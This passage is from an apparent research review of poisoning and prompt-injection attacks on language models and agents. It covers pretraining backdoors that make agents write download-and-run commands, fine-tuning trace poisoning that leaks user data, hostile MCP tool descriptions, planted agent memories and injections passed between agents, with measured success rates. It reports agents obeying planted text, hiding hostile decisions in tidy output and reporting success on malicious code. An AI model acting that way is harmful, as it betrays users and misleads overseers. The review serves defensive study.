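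An attacker choosing pages at random would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents at a success rate of 0.13 per cent. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automation. But the figure of 250 comes from experiments with documents that averaged 1,680 tokens and were mostly gibberish, whereas the planted comments averaged fewer than 38 words of fluent English. Nobody has shown that 250 such comments would create a backdoor.

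The kind of poisoned text matters even more if a developer uses another model to rewrite web pages before training, as some now do to improve quality. In one test, claims that one company was better than another survived rewriting in 65 per cent of documents, but random characters did so in only about 1 per cent, so rewriting would have removed most of the material that Souly and colleagues used.

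HALFLIFE also found that attackers could not plant text in the training data through online advertisements, which anyone can pay to place on other people's pages. The team examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Most slots were empty because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, about three-quarters of the slots held an advertisement in a separate frame whose text the crawler could not read. A few slots contained readable text, but advertisers had written none of it. This route fails because advertising networks isolate their content in these frames, and a crawler that read them could make it work.

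An attacker who can edit an agent's memory or the documents it searches needs none of these steps.

### Larger models that kept less

Graf and colleagues also trained models on the planted text to see whether it would change them. They used five model sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with about 40 training tokens per parameter. The poison had no trigger and consisted of claims favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The team measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a new statement favouring the chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped. They then tuned the models on clean conversations (instruction tuning) and measured again.

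The table gives the change in percentage points compared with an unpoisoned model of the same size.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before tuning | 0.001% poison, after tuning | 0.1% poison, before tuning | 0.1% poison, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
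| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the lower dose had more effect on larger models. This agrees with Souly and colleagues, because the experiment fixed the share of poisoned tokens, not their number. The largest model trained on 20 times as much text as the smallest, and so on 20 times as many poisoned tokens.

After instruction tuning, the pattern reversed. At the higher dose, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect and the largest about 14 per cent. The test used only 20 statements for each of three pairs of companies, so a remaining difference of two or three points is hard to distinguish from none. The same amount of tuning seems to have removed more of the effect from larger models, at least for an opinion that could affect answers to any question about the two companies.

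### A backdoor that ends in a command

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite effect of model size in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They used models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to build agents that carry out tasks by writing computer commands. They poisoned only the pretraining data, where the poison made up 0.1 per cent of 100 billion tokens. The models then went through three stages of training without poison: training on example tasks and conversations, training on which of two answers people preferred, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts.

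The backdoor was meant to make an agent write a command that would download and run a program from the attacker's server. The team tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a family of ordinary-looking file paths that might already exist on a targeted organisation's computers. The agent had 32 tries at each of about 1,000 test requests per trigger. The table gives the results after all three stages of clean training, averaged over three training runs.

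| Parameters | File path, success in any of 32 tries | File path, success per try | Rare string, success in any of 32 tries | Rare string, success per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The paper's headline figure of about 92 per cent counts a request as a success if any of the 32 attempts contained the command. This measure makes sense for an attacker who can wait for many users to meet the trigger. For one person making one request, 50.9 per cent is more relevant. Results also varied widely between training runs. At 1.7 billion parameters, the 32-attempt success rate for file paths ranged from 24 to 84 per cent.

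Unpoisoned models never wrote the command, and without the trigger, poisoned models wrote it in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts. The poison did not reduce the models' ability on ordinary tasks. The researchers searched the agents' output for the command but did not execute it. In a sample of the commands written after file paths, a second model classified 98.5 per cent as functional. Whether such a command ran would depend on the software around the agent.

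The wording of the poisoned documents made a large difference. The documents used for the results in the table stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose. Documents that imitated a conversation with an agent achieved only 3.2 per cent at 4 billion parameters with the file-path trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily replaces a pattern of response but does not correct a claim the model has learned as fact.

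They also used about 100 million tokens of poison, compared with 420,000 for Souly and colleagues. The smallest amount they tried was 0.0005 per cent, or 2,500 documents and about 500,000 tokens. With that amount, which is close to the total in the 250-document experiment, the agent wrote the command for 1.4 per cent of requests when given 32 tries. This result comes from one training run with the weaker, rare-string trigger. In a run with 20 times as much poison, the rate was 0.8 per cent, so neither number is precise. Still, 250 documents is not a known threshold for making a finished agent act.

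Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable. The cause is somewhat uncertain because they trained all three models on the same 100 billion tokens, so the smallest had about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest had 25. Souly and colleagues and Graf and colleagues kept that ratio fixed in their main comparisons across sizes.

The results may also conflict with those of Graf and colleagues because the two teams planted different behaviours. A preference for one company can show up in many answers, while a backdoor stays inactive throughout clean training if its trigger never appears, so that training has little opportunity to correct it. This explanation is plausible, but neither team tested the other's kind of poison, and they used different post-training and measures of success.

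### Poisoned records of agents at work

Developers often improve an agent by fine-tuning it on traces, step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did during a task. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports in its abstract that poisoning 2 per cent of the traces made an agent leak confidential user data with over 80 per cent success when a trigger was present.

Later authors have described this result loosely. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, describes it as poisoning 2 per cent of an agent's "execution trace" in multi-agent systems, which suggests that someone tampered with a small part of what a running agent was reading. In the original study, the 2 per cent was a share of the fine-tuning data, and the tests involved individual agents that browsed websites or used tools for customer service. *Down the rabbit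 hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, a summary from ServiceNow, where the research took place, correctly refers to training traces.

The 2 per cent figure is not a general threshold. The customer-service agent learned from 4,000 traces. The attack never worked with 40 poisoned traces, worked about 1 per cent of the time with 80 (exactly 2 per cent of the traces), and worked 97 per cent of the time with 100. The web agent learned from about 45,000 single steps, and the attack worked 99 per cent of the time when 1 per cent of them were poisoned. A count describes these results better than a percentage, although the number needed differed between the two tasks.

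Boisvert and colleagues also tested an attacker who does not alter the dataset directly. Developers often collect training traces for a smaller model by having a stronger model, the teacher, use websites or tools. If one of those websites or tools contains an indirect prompt injection, the teacher may follow it, and the smaller model is then trained on the record of that mistake. In the web test, such records made up 2.3 per cent of the training data, and training raised the rate at which the smaller model followed the same hidden instruction from 41 to 92 per cent. In the customer-service test, the rate rose from 17 to 100 per cent.

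These backdoors persisted through further training on clean data. In models whose earlier training data was a quarter or half poisoned, the attacks still worked more than 90 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples. This is little evidence about more lightly poisoned models, however. A separate test applied reinforcement learning on clean tasks to a customer-service model trained on traces of which 5 per cent were poisoned. The agent's success rate at ordinary tasks rose from 35 to 45 per cent, while the backdoor's stayed at almost 100 per cent. The reward depended only on finishing the task, so the agent was not penalised for leaking data while doing it.

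Boisvert and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data of models with up to 32 billion parameters. With 5 per cent of the traces poisoned, the attack succeeded 47 per cent of the time on the 3-billion-parameter model and over 99 per cent of the time on the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. But fine-tuning comes late in development, and its data already have the same form as the data the agent will handle in use. The effect of poisoned data from the open web has to last through much more training before fine-tuning begins.

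### Damage to ordinary quality

Poison can also make a model worse at everything else. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied that damage in models trained on randomly corrupted data. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same design, trained for the same time, and tested both on clean text. The damage is

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

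so a Δ of 0.05 means that perplexity is 5 per cent higher. If ε is the poisoned share of the training data, the results roughly followed

Δ ≈ Cεᵃ

where C and a are numbers fitted to the measurements. The exponent a determines how quickly the damage disappears as the poison becomes rarer. If ε falls by a factor of 100, the damage falls by a factor of 10,000 when a = 2, but only by a factor of 100 when a = 1.

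Standard theory predicts a = 2, and a model with one parameter, θ, is enough to see why. Suppose training on clean data would settle at θ₀, where the clean loss is lowest. Loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce, and near its lowest point it has the shape of a bowl:

clean loss ≈ lowest value + ½h(θ − θ₀)²

where h is the steepness of the bowl. The poisoned examples have their own loss, which slopes by some amount g at θ₀. When a share ε of the data is poisoned, training settles where the two influences balance:

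θ − θ₀ ≈ −εg/h

The parameter moves in proportion to ε. Putting that shift into the formula for clean loss gives an increase of about ε²g²/(2h). For small changes, Δ is nearly equal to the increase in loss, so a = 2. The loss curve is flat at its minimum, so a small step away from it raises the loss very little. Halder and colleagues prove the same result for any number of parameters if the loss is smooth and the clean model minimizes it.

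The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. The paper argues that stopping training early cannot account for the fractional exponents of the stronger models. A model that has not reached a minimum of its loss still has a nonzero gradient, but this adds a term proportional to ε, with an exponent of 1.

They propose an explanation based on heavy tails, meaning that rare, extreme cases carry much of the useful information. Imagine a learner that limits the influence of any example to a maximum, τ. A low limit discards information from rare clean examples, causing an error proportional to τ^(−β). A high limit admits more influence from the poison, causing an error proportional to ετ^γ. Here β and γ depend on the data and the attack. At the best limit the two errors are of similar size, and both are proportional to ε^(β/(β+γ)). Loss grows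 with the square of the error, so

a = 2β/(β + γ)

which is below 2 and need not be a whole number.

In the simplified model that the paper solves exactly, the exponent also depends on the amount of data per parameter. For one kind of heavy-tailed data, it is 1 when data are plentiful and ½ when they are limited, and simulations agreed with both values. A measurement at one scale may therefore not predict the damage at another. The link to real language models is more speculative. As a modelling hypothesis, the paper treats limited training time as the equivalent of τ, because training leaves the slowest-learning parts of a model unfinished.

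The law from Halder and colleagues uses the percentage of training data that is poisoned, whereas Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters. The two results are compatible because the law describes average performance on clean text, while Souly and colleagues measured a single response to a rare trigger. Halder and colleagues also poisoned a larger share of their data than backdoor studies do. A developer could find no loss of quality in a model that contains a working backdoor.

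### What these designs cannot show about frontier models

The largest model these teams pretrained on poisoned data had 13 billion parameters, and the largest pretrained agent had 4 billion. Hu and colleagues say frontier models are orders of magnitude larger than those agents. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as models grow, or for more harmful behaviour.

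Souly and colleagues tested only 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, so the number needed could have risen from just over 100 for their smallest model to 250 for their largest without their results showing it. If it kept growing at that rate, poisoning a dataset of 26 trillion tokens, a hundred times their largest, would take about 1,000 documents, which is still a tiny share of the data. This estimate applies only to a simple behaviour measured before post-training, and whether the result holds beyond those conditions may be a more important uncertainty than the exact count.

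It is much harder to predict whether the effect of poisoned data will survive later training. Graf and colleagues found that the effect faded more in larger models, while Hu and colleagues found that it became stronger as model size increased, but the model sizes they tested barely overlap. Both used far simpler post-training than a leading company would. None of these experiments included the stage that many developers add between pretraining and post-training, in which they concentrate on their best data.

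The planted behaviours were also simple: gibberish, a change of language, a preference between companies, compliance with harmful requests, or a fixed command or leak. A backdoor that adds a subtle security flaw suited to each program an agent writes would do more damage and be harder to spot, but Hu and colleagues leave open whether pretraining poison can produce one. Estimates of what gets into a training set are also limited because HALFLIFE measured one public set of filters, and the largest companies' crawlers and filters may differ.

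In the experiments, researchers knew the trigger and could compare each poisoned model with a clean one. An outsider testing a commercial model has neither advantage, so failing to find a backdoor is only weak evidence that there is none.

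## Experiments on tools, agent memory and messages between agents

Hostile text that an agent reads while it works can take effect at once, whereas poisoned training data can take effect only after a developer collects it, trains a model on it and releases the model. Researchers have tested hostile text in tool descriptions, in the documents and memories an agent looks up, and in messages from other agents. In nearly all of these experiments, they planted the text themselves and then measured what the agent did.

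### Poisoned tool descriptions

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of tool poisoning and used the tool lists of 45 real MCP servers. The team gave each model a server's genuine list with one poisoned tool added, followed by an ordinary user request. The attacker controlled only the added tool. An attack succeeded if the model issued a call that would make a genuine tool carry out the poisoned tool's hidden instruction, for example by reading a private file. The team recorded these calls but did not confirm that any harm followed.

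Across 1,348 cases and 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5 per cent of the time on average. The rate ranged from 5.1 per cent for Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off to 72.8 per cent for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more often than any other model, but still in under 3 per cent of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the instruction, but in 18.9 per cent of failures it called the poisoned tool itself. The team scored this as a failure because such a call is easier to notice, but a real attacker might be satisfied with it.

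The most effective attacks changed one input to a tool call that the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email. They succeeded 46.7 per cent of the time, compared with 26.7 and 36.7 per cent for two kinds of attack that made the model use a different tool. Results from one channel did not carry over to another. Wang, Gao and colleagues took hostile instructions from InjecAgent, an older test that hides them in tool results, and put them in tool descriptions, where they almost never worked on Qwen3-8b. They suggest that a tool's result has more influence because it is the newest text in the model's context, while a description is one of many that arrived earlier.

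They also concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Turning on reasoning raised the rate for all four Qwen3 models, by 22 to 35 percentage points. Model size had no consistent effect. With reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter model had the lowest rate of the four, and the 32-billion-parameter model had a higher rate than the 235-billion-parameter model. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*, reached a similar conclusion about capability after attacks on GPT-4o succeeded almost every time. The leading models in that paper came out in 2024 and 2025.

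Several newer models do much better. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested 18 models in July 2026 and executed the models' tool calls. The attacker had published a server, which the victim installed next to a legitimate one, and controlled its tool descriptions and replies. The agent's workspace held a planted secret, and a test server recorded anything that reached the attacker's address. They ran 45 attack scenarios on each model through 12 software set-ups. Excluding errors and skipped runs, 22.9 per cent of 9,215 runs counted as vulnerable. The table gives the rates for ten of the models.

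| Model | Vulnerable runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Not every vulnerable run ended in theft. The test server received the secret in 255 runs (2.8 per cent of the total). In about half of the vulnerable runs, the model addressed a call to the attacker through a tool on the hostile server, which only logged the call. In others, the model opened the planted file but didn't send it anywhere. A real hostile server would have received whatever the logged calls contained, so the actual theft rate would probably be between 2.8 per cent and the 22.9 per cent of runs that were vulnerable.

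In four of its ten vulnerable runs, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the call.

Newer models were not always safer either. Anthropic's models improved from one generation to the next, but Mistral Large 3 was twice as vulnerable as Mistral Large 2. Comparing results between experiments is even riskier. DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 70.9 per cent in *MCPTox* and 3.6 per cent in the 2026 test, but the two teams used different attacks and measures of success, and may have used different versions of the model. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often each model completed its task without an attack, so a model that is poor at using tools could look resistant.

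Newer models may be more resistant only to attacks that contain suspicious text. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) examines WebMCP, a way for web pages to offer tools to an agent in the browser, and compares GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three later models. Attacks that relied on the wording of a tool's description worked less often or about equally often on the later models, and the success rate of one fell from 35 to 17 per cent. Two attacks that relied only on a tool being present still succeeded 94 and 100 per cent of the time.

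### How the application changes the result

The same model can behave differently in different applications. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When MCP Servers Attack*, assumed that a user had installed a server written entirely by the attacker. They built 12 such servers and tested most of them in Claude Desktop, the code editor Cursor and a simple application of their own. They used GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran each attack 15 times for each combination of application and model.

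Six attacks succeeded every time. Five of these used harmful code or launch settings in the server itself. The applications ran what the user had installed, so the attacker did not have to deceive a model.

With GPT-4o, the attack through poisoned tool descriptions always worked in the team's own application and never in Cursor. The success rate in the team's application fell from 100 to 6.7 per cent, or one trial in 15, when they copied in Cursor's system prompt, the standing instructions an application gives its model. The same prompt did little to protect other models. In Cursor, the attack succeeded every time with Claude Sonnet 4 and o3.

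The way an application passed data to the model also affected the results. Claude Desktop passed data from a server to Claude Sonnet 4 as a text file, and the model followed instructions hidden in that data in every trial. In the team's application, which inserted the data directly into the user's message, the rate was 13.3 per cent.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, compared seven applications in November 2025. The attacker in their tests controlled the tool descriptions on a server the user had connected. They rated an outcome safe if the application or its model prevented the attack, partial if the attack went ahead with warnings or limits, and unsafe if it succeeded undetected.

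| Application | Reading private files | Logging the user's activity | Creating a deceptive link | Running remote code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
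| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Three things account for many of these differences:

- *What the user is shown.* Some applications display a tool's full description during set-up but not when the tool runs. Claude Desktop and Cline show every input in their approval windows, but the user has to scroll sideways to read a long one, and stolen data can sit beyond the visible part. Continue created the deceptive link but showed its real address when the user pointed at it.
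- *What needs approval.* Cursor let a tool read private files once the user had approved the call, without warning of the risk. People who approve many calls a day also tend to stop reading the requests.
- *What is checked.* Five of the seven applications accepted tool descriptions without examining them, and the other two did only limited checks. Many of the safe ratings came from the model refusing, so they could change if the user chose another model.

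Huang and colleagues' evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. Cursor ran a mixture of models, while Gemini CLI and Langflow each ran a different model from the rest. Claude Desktop, Continue and Claude Code all ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their ratings never differed by more than one grade. They also name Cline among the safest applications even though it failed the remote code test. They report that Cline ran the code "when explicitly instructed", so it is unclear how much the poisoned description contributed.

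Applications differ partly because the software they are built on leaves defences to the developer. Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library that connects a model to its tools. Shaikh and Montaruli found no deliberate defence against tool poisoning in any of the 12 set-ups they tested, and in nine of them the average attack success rate was between 23.4 and 26.1 per cent. The rate was 16.6 per cent for Pydantic AI, because it rejects two tools with the same name, and 4.6 per cent for AG2, because its way of running tools seldom completed the outgoing call. Every model received the same system prompt, so the experiment did not measure the effect of different prompts, one of the main differences that Zhao and colleagues had found between finished applications.

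The two researchers reported five problems to four organisations, which rejected all five reports. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library should pass on exactly what a server supplies. Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. Developers of the MCP software kit said that the host application should review tool calls. Together, these replies leave the application's developer, and often its user, to decide whether to trust the server.

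### Planted documents and memories

The early experiments on stored text used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the closest matches along with the question. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou and colleagues (2024) assumed that an attacker could add documents to the collection and wanted the model to give a specific wrong answer to a specific question. Planting five texts per question in a collection of millions produced that answer 90 per cent of the time.

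A large collection offers little protection because the model sees only the few documents the search returns. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes, however, that the attack works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among those few. A question with many good sources is therefore harder to attack than an obscure one.

Agent memory differs from a document collection because the agent's own software writes to it. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed one piece of hostile text through five memory systems. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.6-Luna, worked through a series of office, travel, banking or messaging tasks. It started each task with a fresh context, so only memory carried information from one task to the next. The attacker added the hostile text to one tool result during the first task and did nothing more.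 The researchers then checked whether the memory system kept the text, whether the system retrieved it in later tasks and whether the agent acted on it.

The chance that the agent acts on the text in a later task is

P(acted) = P(retrieved) × P(acted, given retrieved)

For the memory system A-MEM, the overall rate is 0.898 × 0.234, or about 21 per cent. The last column of the table gives the overall rate for each memory system after a second model had repeatedly rewritten the text to suit that system.

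| Memory system | Text stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on when retrieved | Acted on, all later tasks | Acted on, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

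Four of the five systems had little trouble storing the text and differed mainly in what they retrieved. Graphiti kept the text but returned short facts about how things were related, which often left out the instruction. Mem0 uses a model to extract facts before saving them, which may have removed the instruction in many cases.

Attacks succeeded less often when the memory already held other material. In mixed series of tasks that began with about 50 earlier conversations in memory, the agent acted on the text in at most 5.3 per cent of later tasks, and never with Letta. Even so, 45 per cent of the series that used Memora contained at least one successful attack.

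Coding agents often keep their memory in plain files that the user can also edit. In *Bad Memory* (2026), Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues planted instructions in such files and then gave the agents ordinary work, running ten trials for each combination of model and attack. Claude Opus 4.7, in Claude Code, never exposed a private key, but in nine trials it followed a planted instruction to install an outdated package with known flaws. GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's Codex, also never exposed the key, but it installed the package in eight trials and recommended the attacker's chosen credit card in all ten. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, exposed the key in eight trials.

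In a series that combined different attacks, Opus 4.7 followed the fewest planted instructions but left the planted text in place 93 per cent of the time. It sometimes warned the user and asked whether to delete the text. Any hostile instruction left in place would still be there if the user later switched to a weaker model.

An agent's own earlier work could also make an instruction look normal. In one repeated test, Haiku 4.5 obeyed the instruction to expose the key in 60 per cent of first sessions and in all second sessions. By the second session, the project contained a file in which the agent had already exposed the key, and the agent seemed to treat that file as a precedent. Similarly, agents in the *MemoryDojo* experiments that acted on planted text sometimes saved new memories repeating it.

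Outside text got into memory more easily in some of these experiments than in others. Gadgil and colleagues tried informally to make agents copy hostile text into their own memory files and had little success, so they began their measurements with the text already there. In *MemoryDojo*, software automatically saved a record of each session, including tool results, and the hostile text nearly always got in. The results probably differ because an agent can refuse to add the text when it edits a trusted file itself, but not when software saves everything automatically.

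Loading memory automatically also increases the risk. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, found the agent Hermes substantially more vulnerable than OpenClaw. Hermes adds its saved memory to the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls the search tool. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), planted memories often still worked after five harmless interactions, and their success rate showed no general decline. In the longer series in *MemoryDojo*, planted memories became less effective over dozens of tasks in four of the five systems.

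An agent may follow a hostile rule saved in its memory without the user noticing. In Wang, Feng and colleagues' *MemHarmBench* (2026), an agent first read a document containing such a rule, and the researchers then removed the document and began a new session. Across four combinations of agent and model, 59 to 76 per cent of later decisions followed the rule. On average, in 56 per cent of cases the agent made a hostile decision but finished the task with no visible irregularity. In one example, an expense summary was complete and tidy but named the wrong company to be paid. These figures cover only cases in which the agent had saved the rule, and the first task had explicitly asked it to adopt a working convention.

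### Messages between agents

When several agents share a job, each message between them may cross another trust boundary. Suppose the travel agency uses one agent to read web pages, another to plan trips and a third to make bookings. A malicious request on a hotel's page reaches the reading agent as outside content. The planner then receives it in the reading agent's summary, and the booking agent receives it as part of the planner's instructions. At each step, the same request appears to come from a more trusted source. Unless the software records where each statement came from, the booking agent cannot trace the request to the hotel's page.

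Experiments in 2024 extended Greshake and colleagues' work on self-spreading text. In the Morris II study, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi made a prompt spread between email assistants without any clicks, because each infected assistant included the prompt in messages it wrote. Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* applied the same idea to groups of agents working on one task. Both studies used models that are now old.

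One agent's refusal does not necessarily protect a group. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman and colleagues (2025) gave groups of agents tasks involving a hostile local file or web page. The attacker controlled the file or page but none of the agents. An attack succeeded if the group ran code that gave the attacker control of the computer.

In one experiment with the framework AutoGen, the coding agent refused to write the harmful program. The file-reading agent then wrote one itself, with a note that nobody should run it, and a third agent ran it. A test of a single model would have recorded the coding agent's response as a successful refusal. In several experiments with CrewAI, another framework, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and put warnings in it, but reported success to the agent in charge, which then ordered it to run the code.

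In 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a different attacker, a remote agent that the victim has chosen to work with over A2A. Because an A2A exchange can continue over several messages, the hostile agent can add its own requests to an otherwise normal conversation before it delivers the expected answer. In Unit 42's demonstrations, a financial assistant revealed internal information to a hostile research agent and bought shares that its user had not asked for. The attack exploited the assistant's trust in a legitimately connected agent and did not require a flaw in A2A.

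Authentication would not have stopped this attack, because the hostile agent could have proved its real identity. Authentication keeps out impostors, reveals whether anyone altered a message in transit and helps investigators establish who sent it. But if an honest agent repeats an instruction it read on a hostile web page, the message is an attack even though the sender's identity is genuine. The receiving agent has to check separately whether the sender is entitled to request a particular action, and on whose behalf.

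There is little evidence on newer models. The July 2026 test by Shaikh and Montaruli included one scenario in which hostile text passed between agents, and the attack succeeded in 16 of 120 runs (13.3 per cent). The paper reports that this scenario ran only in AG2, but one scenario with 18 models could have produced at most 18 runs there, not 120. The figure is therefore weak evidence about any particular framework. It also combines results from all the models, so it does not show whether those that resist poisoned tool descriptions also resist bad advice from another agent.

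### From laboratory rates to real risk

A success rate from these experiments is only one part of the risk to a user:

P(harm) = P(hostile text reaches the agent) × P(agent acts, given the text) × P(harm, given the action)

Most of the experiments measured the middle term and set the first to 1. *MemSecBench* (2026), another test of agent memory, explicitly assumes that the attacker's content reaches the agent and that the agent's software tries to save it. Tests of tool poisoning assume that the user has already connected a hostile server. These assumptions are reasonable for comparing models, but they leave out the difficulty of getting text to a victim. That may be as simple as posting a web page or as hard as altering a private file, so an attack with a 90 per cent success rate by one route can be less dangerous than one with a 10 per cent rate by another.

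The last term depends on the agent's permissions and on whether anyone reviews its calls. *MCPTox* stopped at the model's call, so it could not measure this term.

The middle term is also not the chance that any one attempt will work, because results tend to repeat. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their whole set of tests twice, and 93.5 per cent of individual results were the same both times. The totals were also almost identical, which suggests that about 85 per cent of the attacks that succeeded in one run succeeded in the other. An attacker who finds a combination that works can therefore expect it to keep working. *MemoryDojo* found a similar pattern. With Letta and the original text, the agent acted on the planted instruction in 15.3 per cent of later tasks, but only 16.7 per cent of the series contained any success, so the attack tended to affect nearly every later task in a series or none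 of them.

Laboratory rates can also be too low. Most of these tests used fixed attacks, while a real attacker can revise the text after each failure. In *MemoryDojo*, rewriting the attack text roughly tripled the overall rate for Letta but barely changed it for Graphiti. The scenarios in the July 2026 test came from published techniques, and the paper acknowledges that some models may have seen similar examples in training. The model with a rate of 0.4 per cent strongly resisted those 45 scenarios, but an attack written specifically for it could succeed more often.

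## Measurements of public MCP servers

The laboratory tests of tool poisoning began with a hostile server already connected to the agent. How likely this is for a real user depends partly on which servers the public can install and whether those servers change afterwards. To study public servers, researchers in 2026 scanned the source code of registered servers, tested servers running on the internet, and reviewed entries in the CVE catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

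### Source code in the official registry

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected all 21,643 entries in the official MCP registry in August 2026 and obtained source code for 14,353 of them, about two thirds. A scanner searched the code for 31 patterns, each suggesting one of eight kinds of weakness. It did not run the servers, so a match suggests a vulnerability but does not confirm one.

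Kraishan checked 414 of the scanner's results by hand to find out how often it was wrong. Of these, 294 were matches, 42 for each of the seven kinds of weakness the scanner had found, and 120 were files in which it had found nothing. Overall, 56 per cent of the matches were real weaknesses. The scanner did well when a single line of code was enough to show whether a weakness was real, such as a line that accepts any version of a software package. It did badly on command injection, in which text from outside becomes part of a command that the computer runs. It could detect that a program ran a command, but not whether an outsider could influence that command.

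Kraishan then corrected each count for false alarms:

corrected share = (servers flagged ÷ servers scanned) × share of checked matches that were real

The scanner flagged 1,373 servers (9.57 per cent) as exposed to a network without authentication. Thirty of the 42 matches checked were real, so the corrected share is about 6.8 per cent (9.57% × 0.71). The same correction for command injection reduces the share from 1.06 per cent to about 0.18 per cent (1.06% × 0.17), or roughly 25 servers.

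| Weakness | Servers flagged | Share of servers | Real matches, of 42 checked | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network exposure without authentication | 1,373 | 9.57% | 30 | 6.83% |
| Software packages with no fixed or verified version | 425 | 2.96% | 39 | 2.75% |
| Fetching web addresses without checking them | 191 | 1.33% | 30 | 0.95% |
| Token passthrough | 98 | 0.68% | 33 | 0.54% |
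| Careless handling of passwords and keys | 99 | 0.69% | 16 | 0.26% |
| Broader permissions than needed | 127 | 0.88% | 10 | 0.21% |
| Command injection | 152 | 1.06% | 7 | 0.18% |
| Tool poisoning | 0 | 0% | None to check | None |

The corrected figures are imprecise because they are based on only 42 checks for each weakness, all done by one person. The 95 per cent confidence interval for network exposure is 5.4 to 7.9 per cent.

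Three settings account for most of the exposure: accepting connections from any network, switching authentication off, and letting any website send requests. Kraishan blames the defaults in the templates and frameworks that developers start from. Depending on where the owner runs such a server, a firewall may still block outsiders from reaching it.

The correction removes false alarms but does not account for weaknesses the scanner missed. Kraishan considers the misses few, because only 2 of the 120 files checked without a match contained a real weakness. But the scan covered more than 240,000 files without a match, and if those 120 were typical, about 4,000 of them have a weakness. Both missed cases were token passthrough, in which a server takes a credential meant for itself or someone else and forwards it to another service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* says the MCP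 specification forbids this, partly because the other service can no longer tell who is making the request. The scanner flagged token passthrough on only 98 servers. Two missed cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but the true share could be far above 0.54 per cent.

A server's popularity is a weak predictor of whether it has these weaknesses. Among the tenth of servers with the most GitHub stars, 7.5 per cent had a match for a high-severity weakness. The rate was 18.6 per cent in the second-lowest tenth, but it rose and fell irregularly between the two. Larger programs had more matches, partly because more code gives each pattern more chances to match. After allowing for size, age and upkeep, the odds of a match for a server with 1,000 stars were about a fifth of those for a server with none. Even so, all the characteristics a user could see explained very little of the variation.

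### No overt tool poisoning

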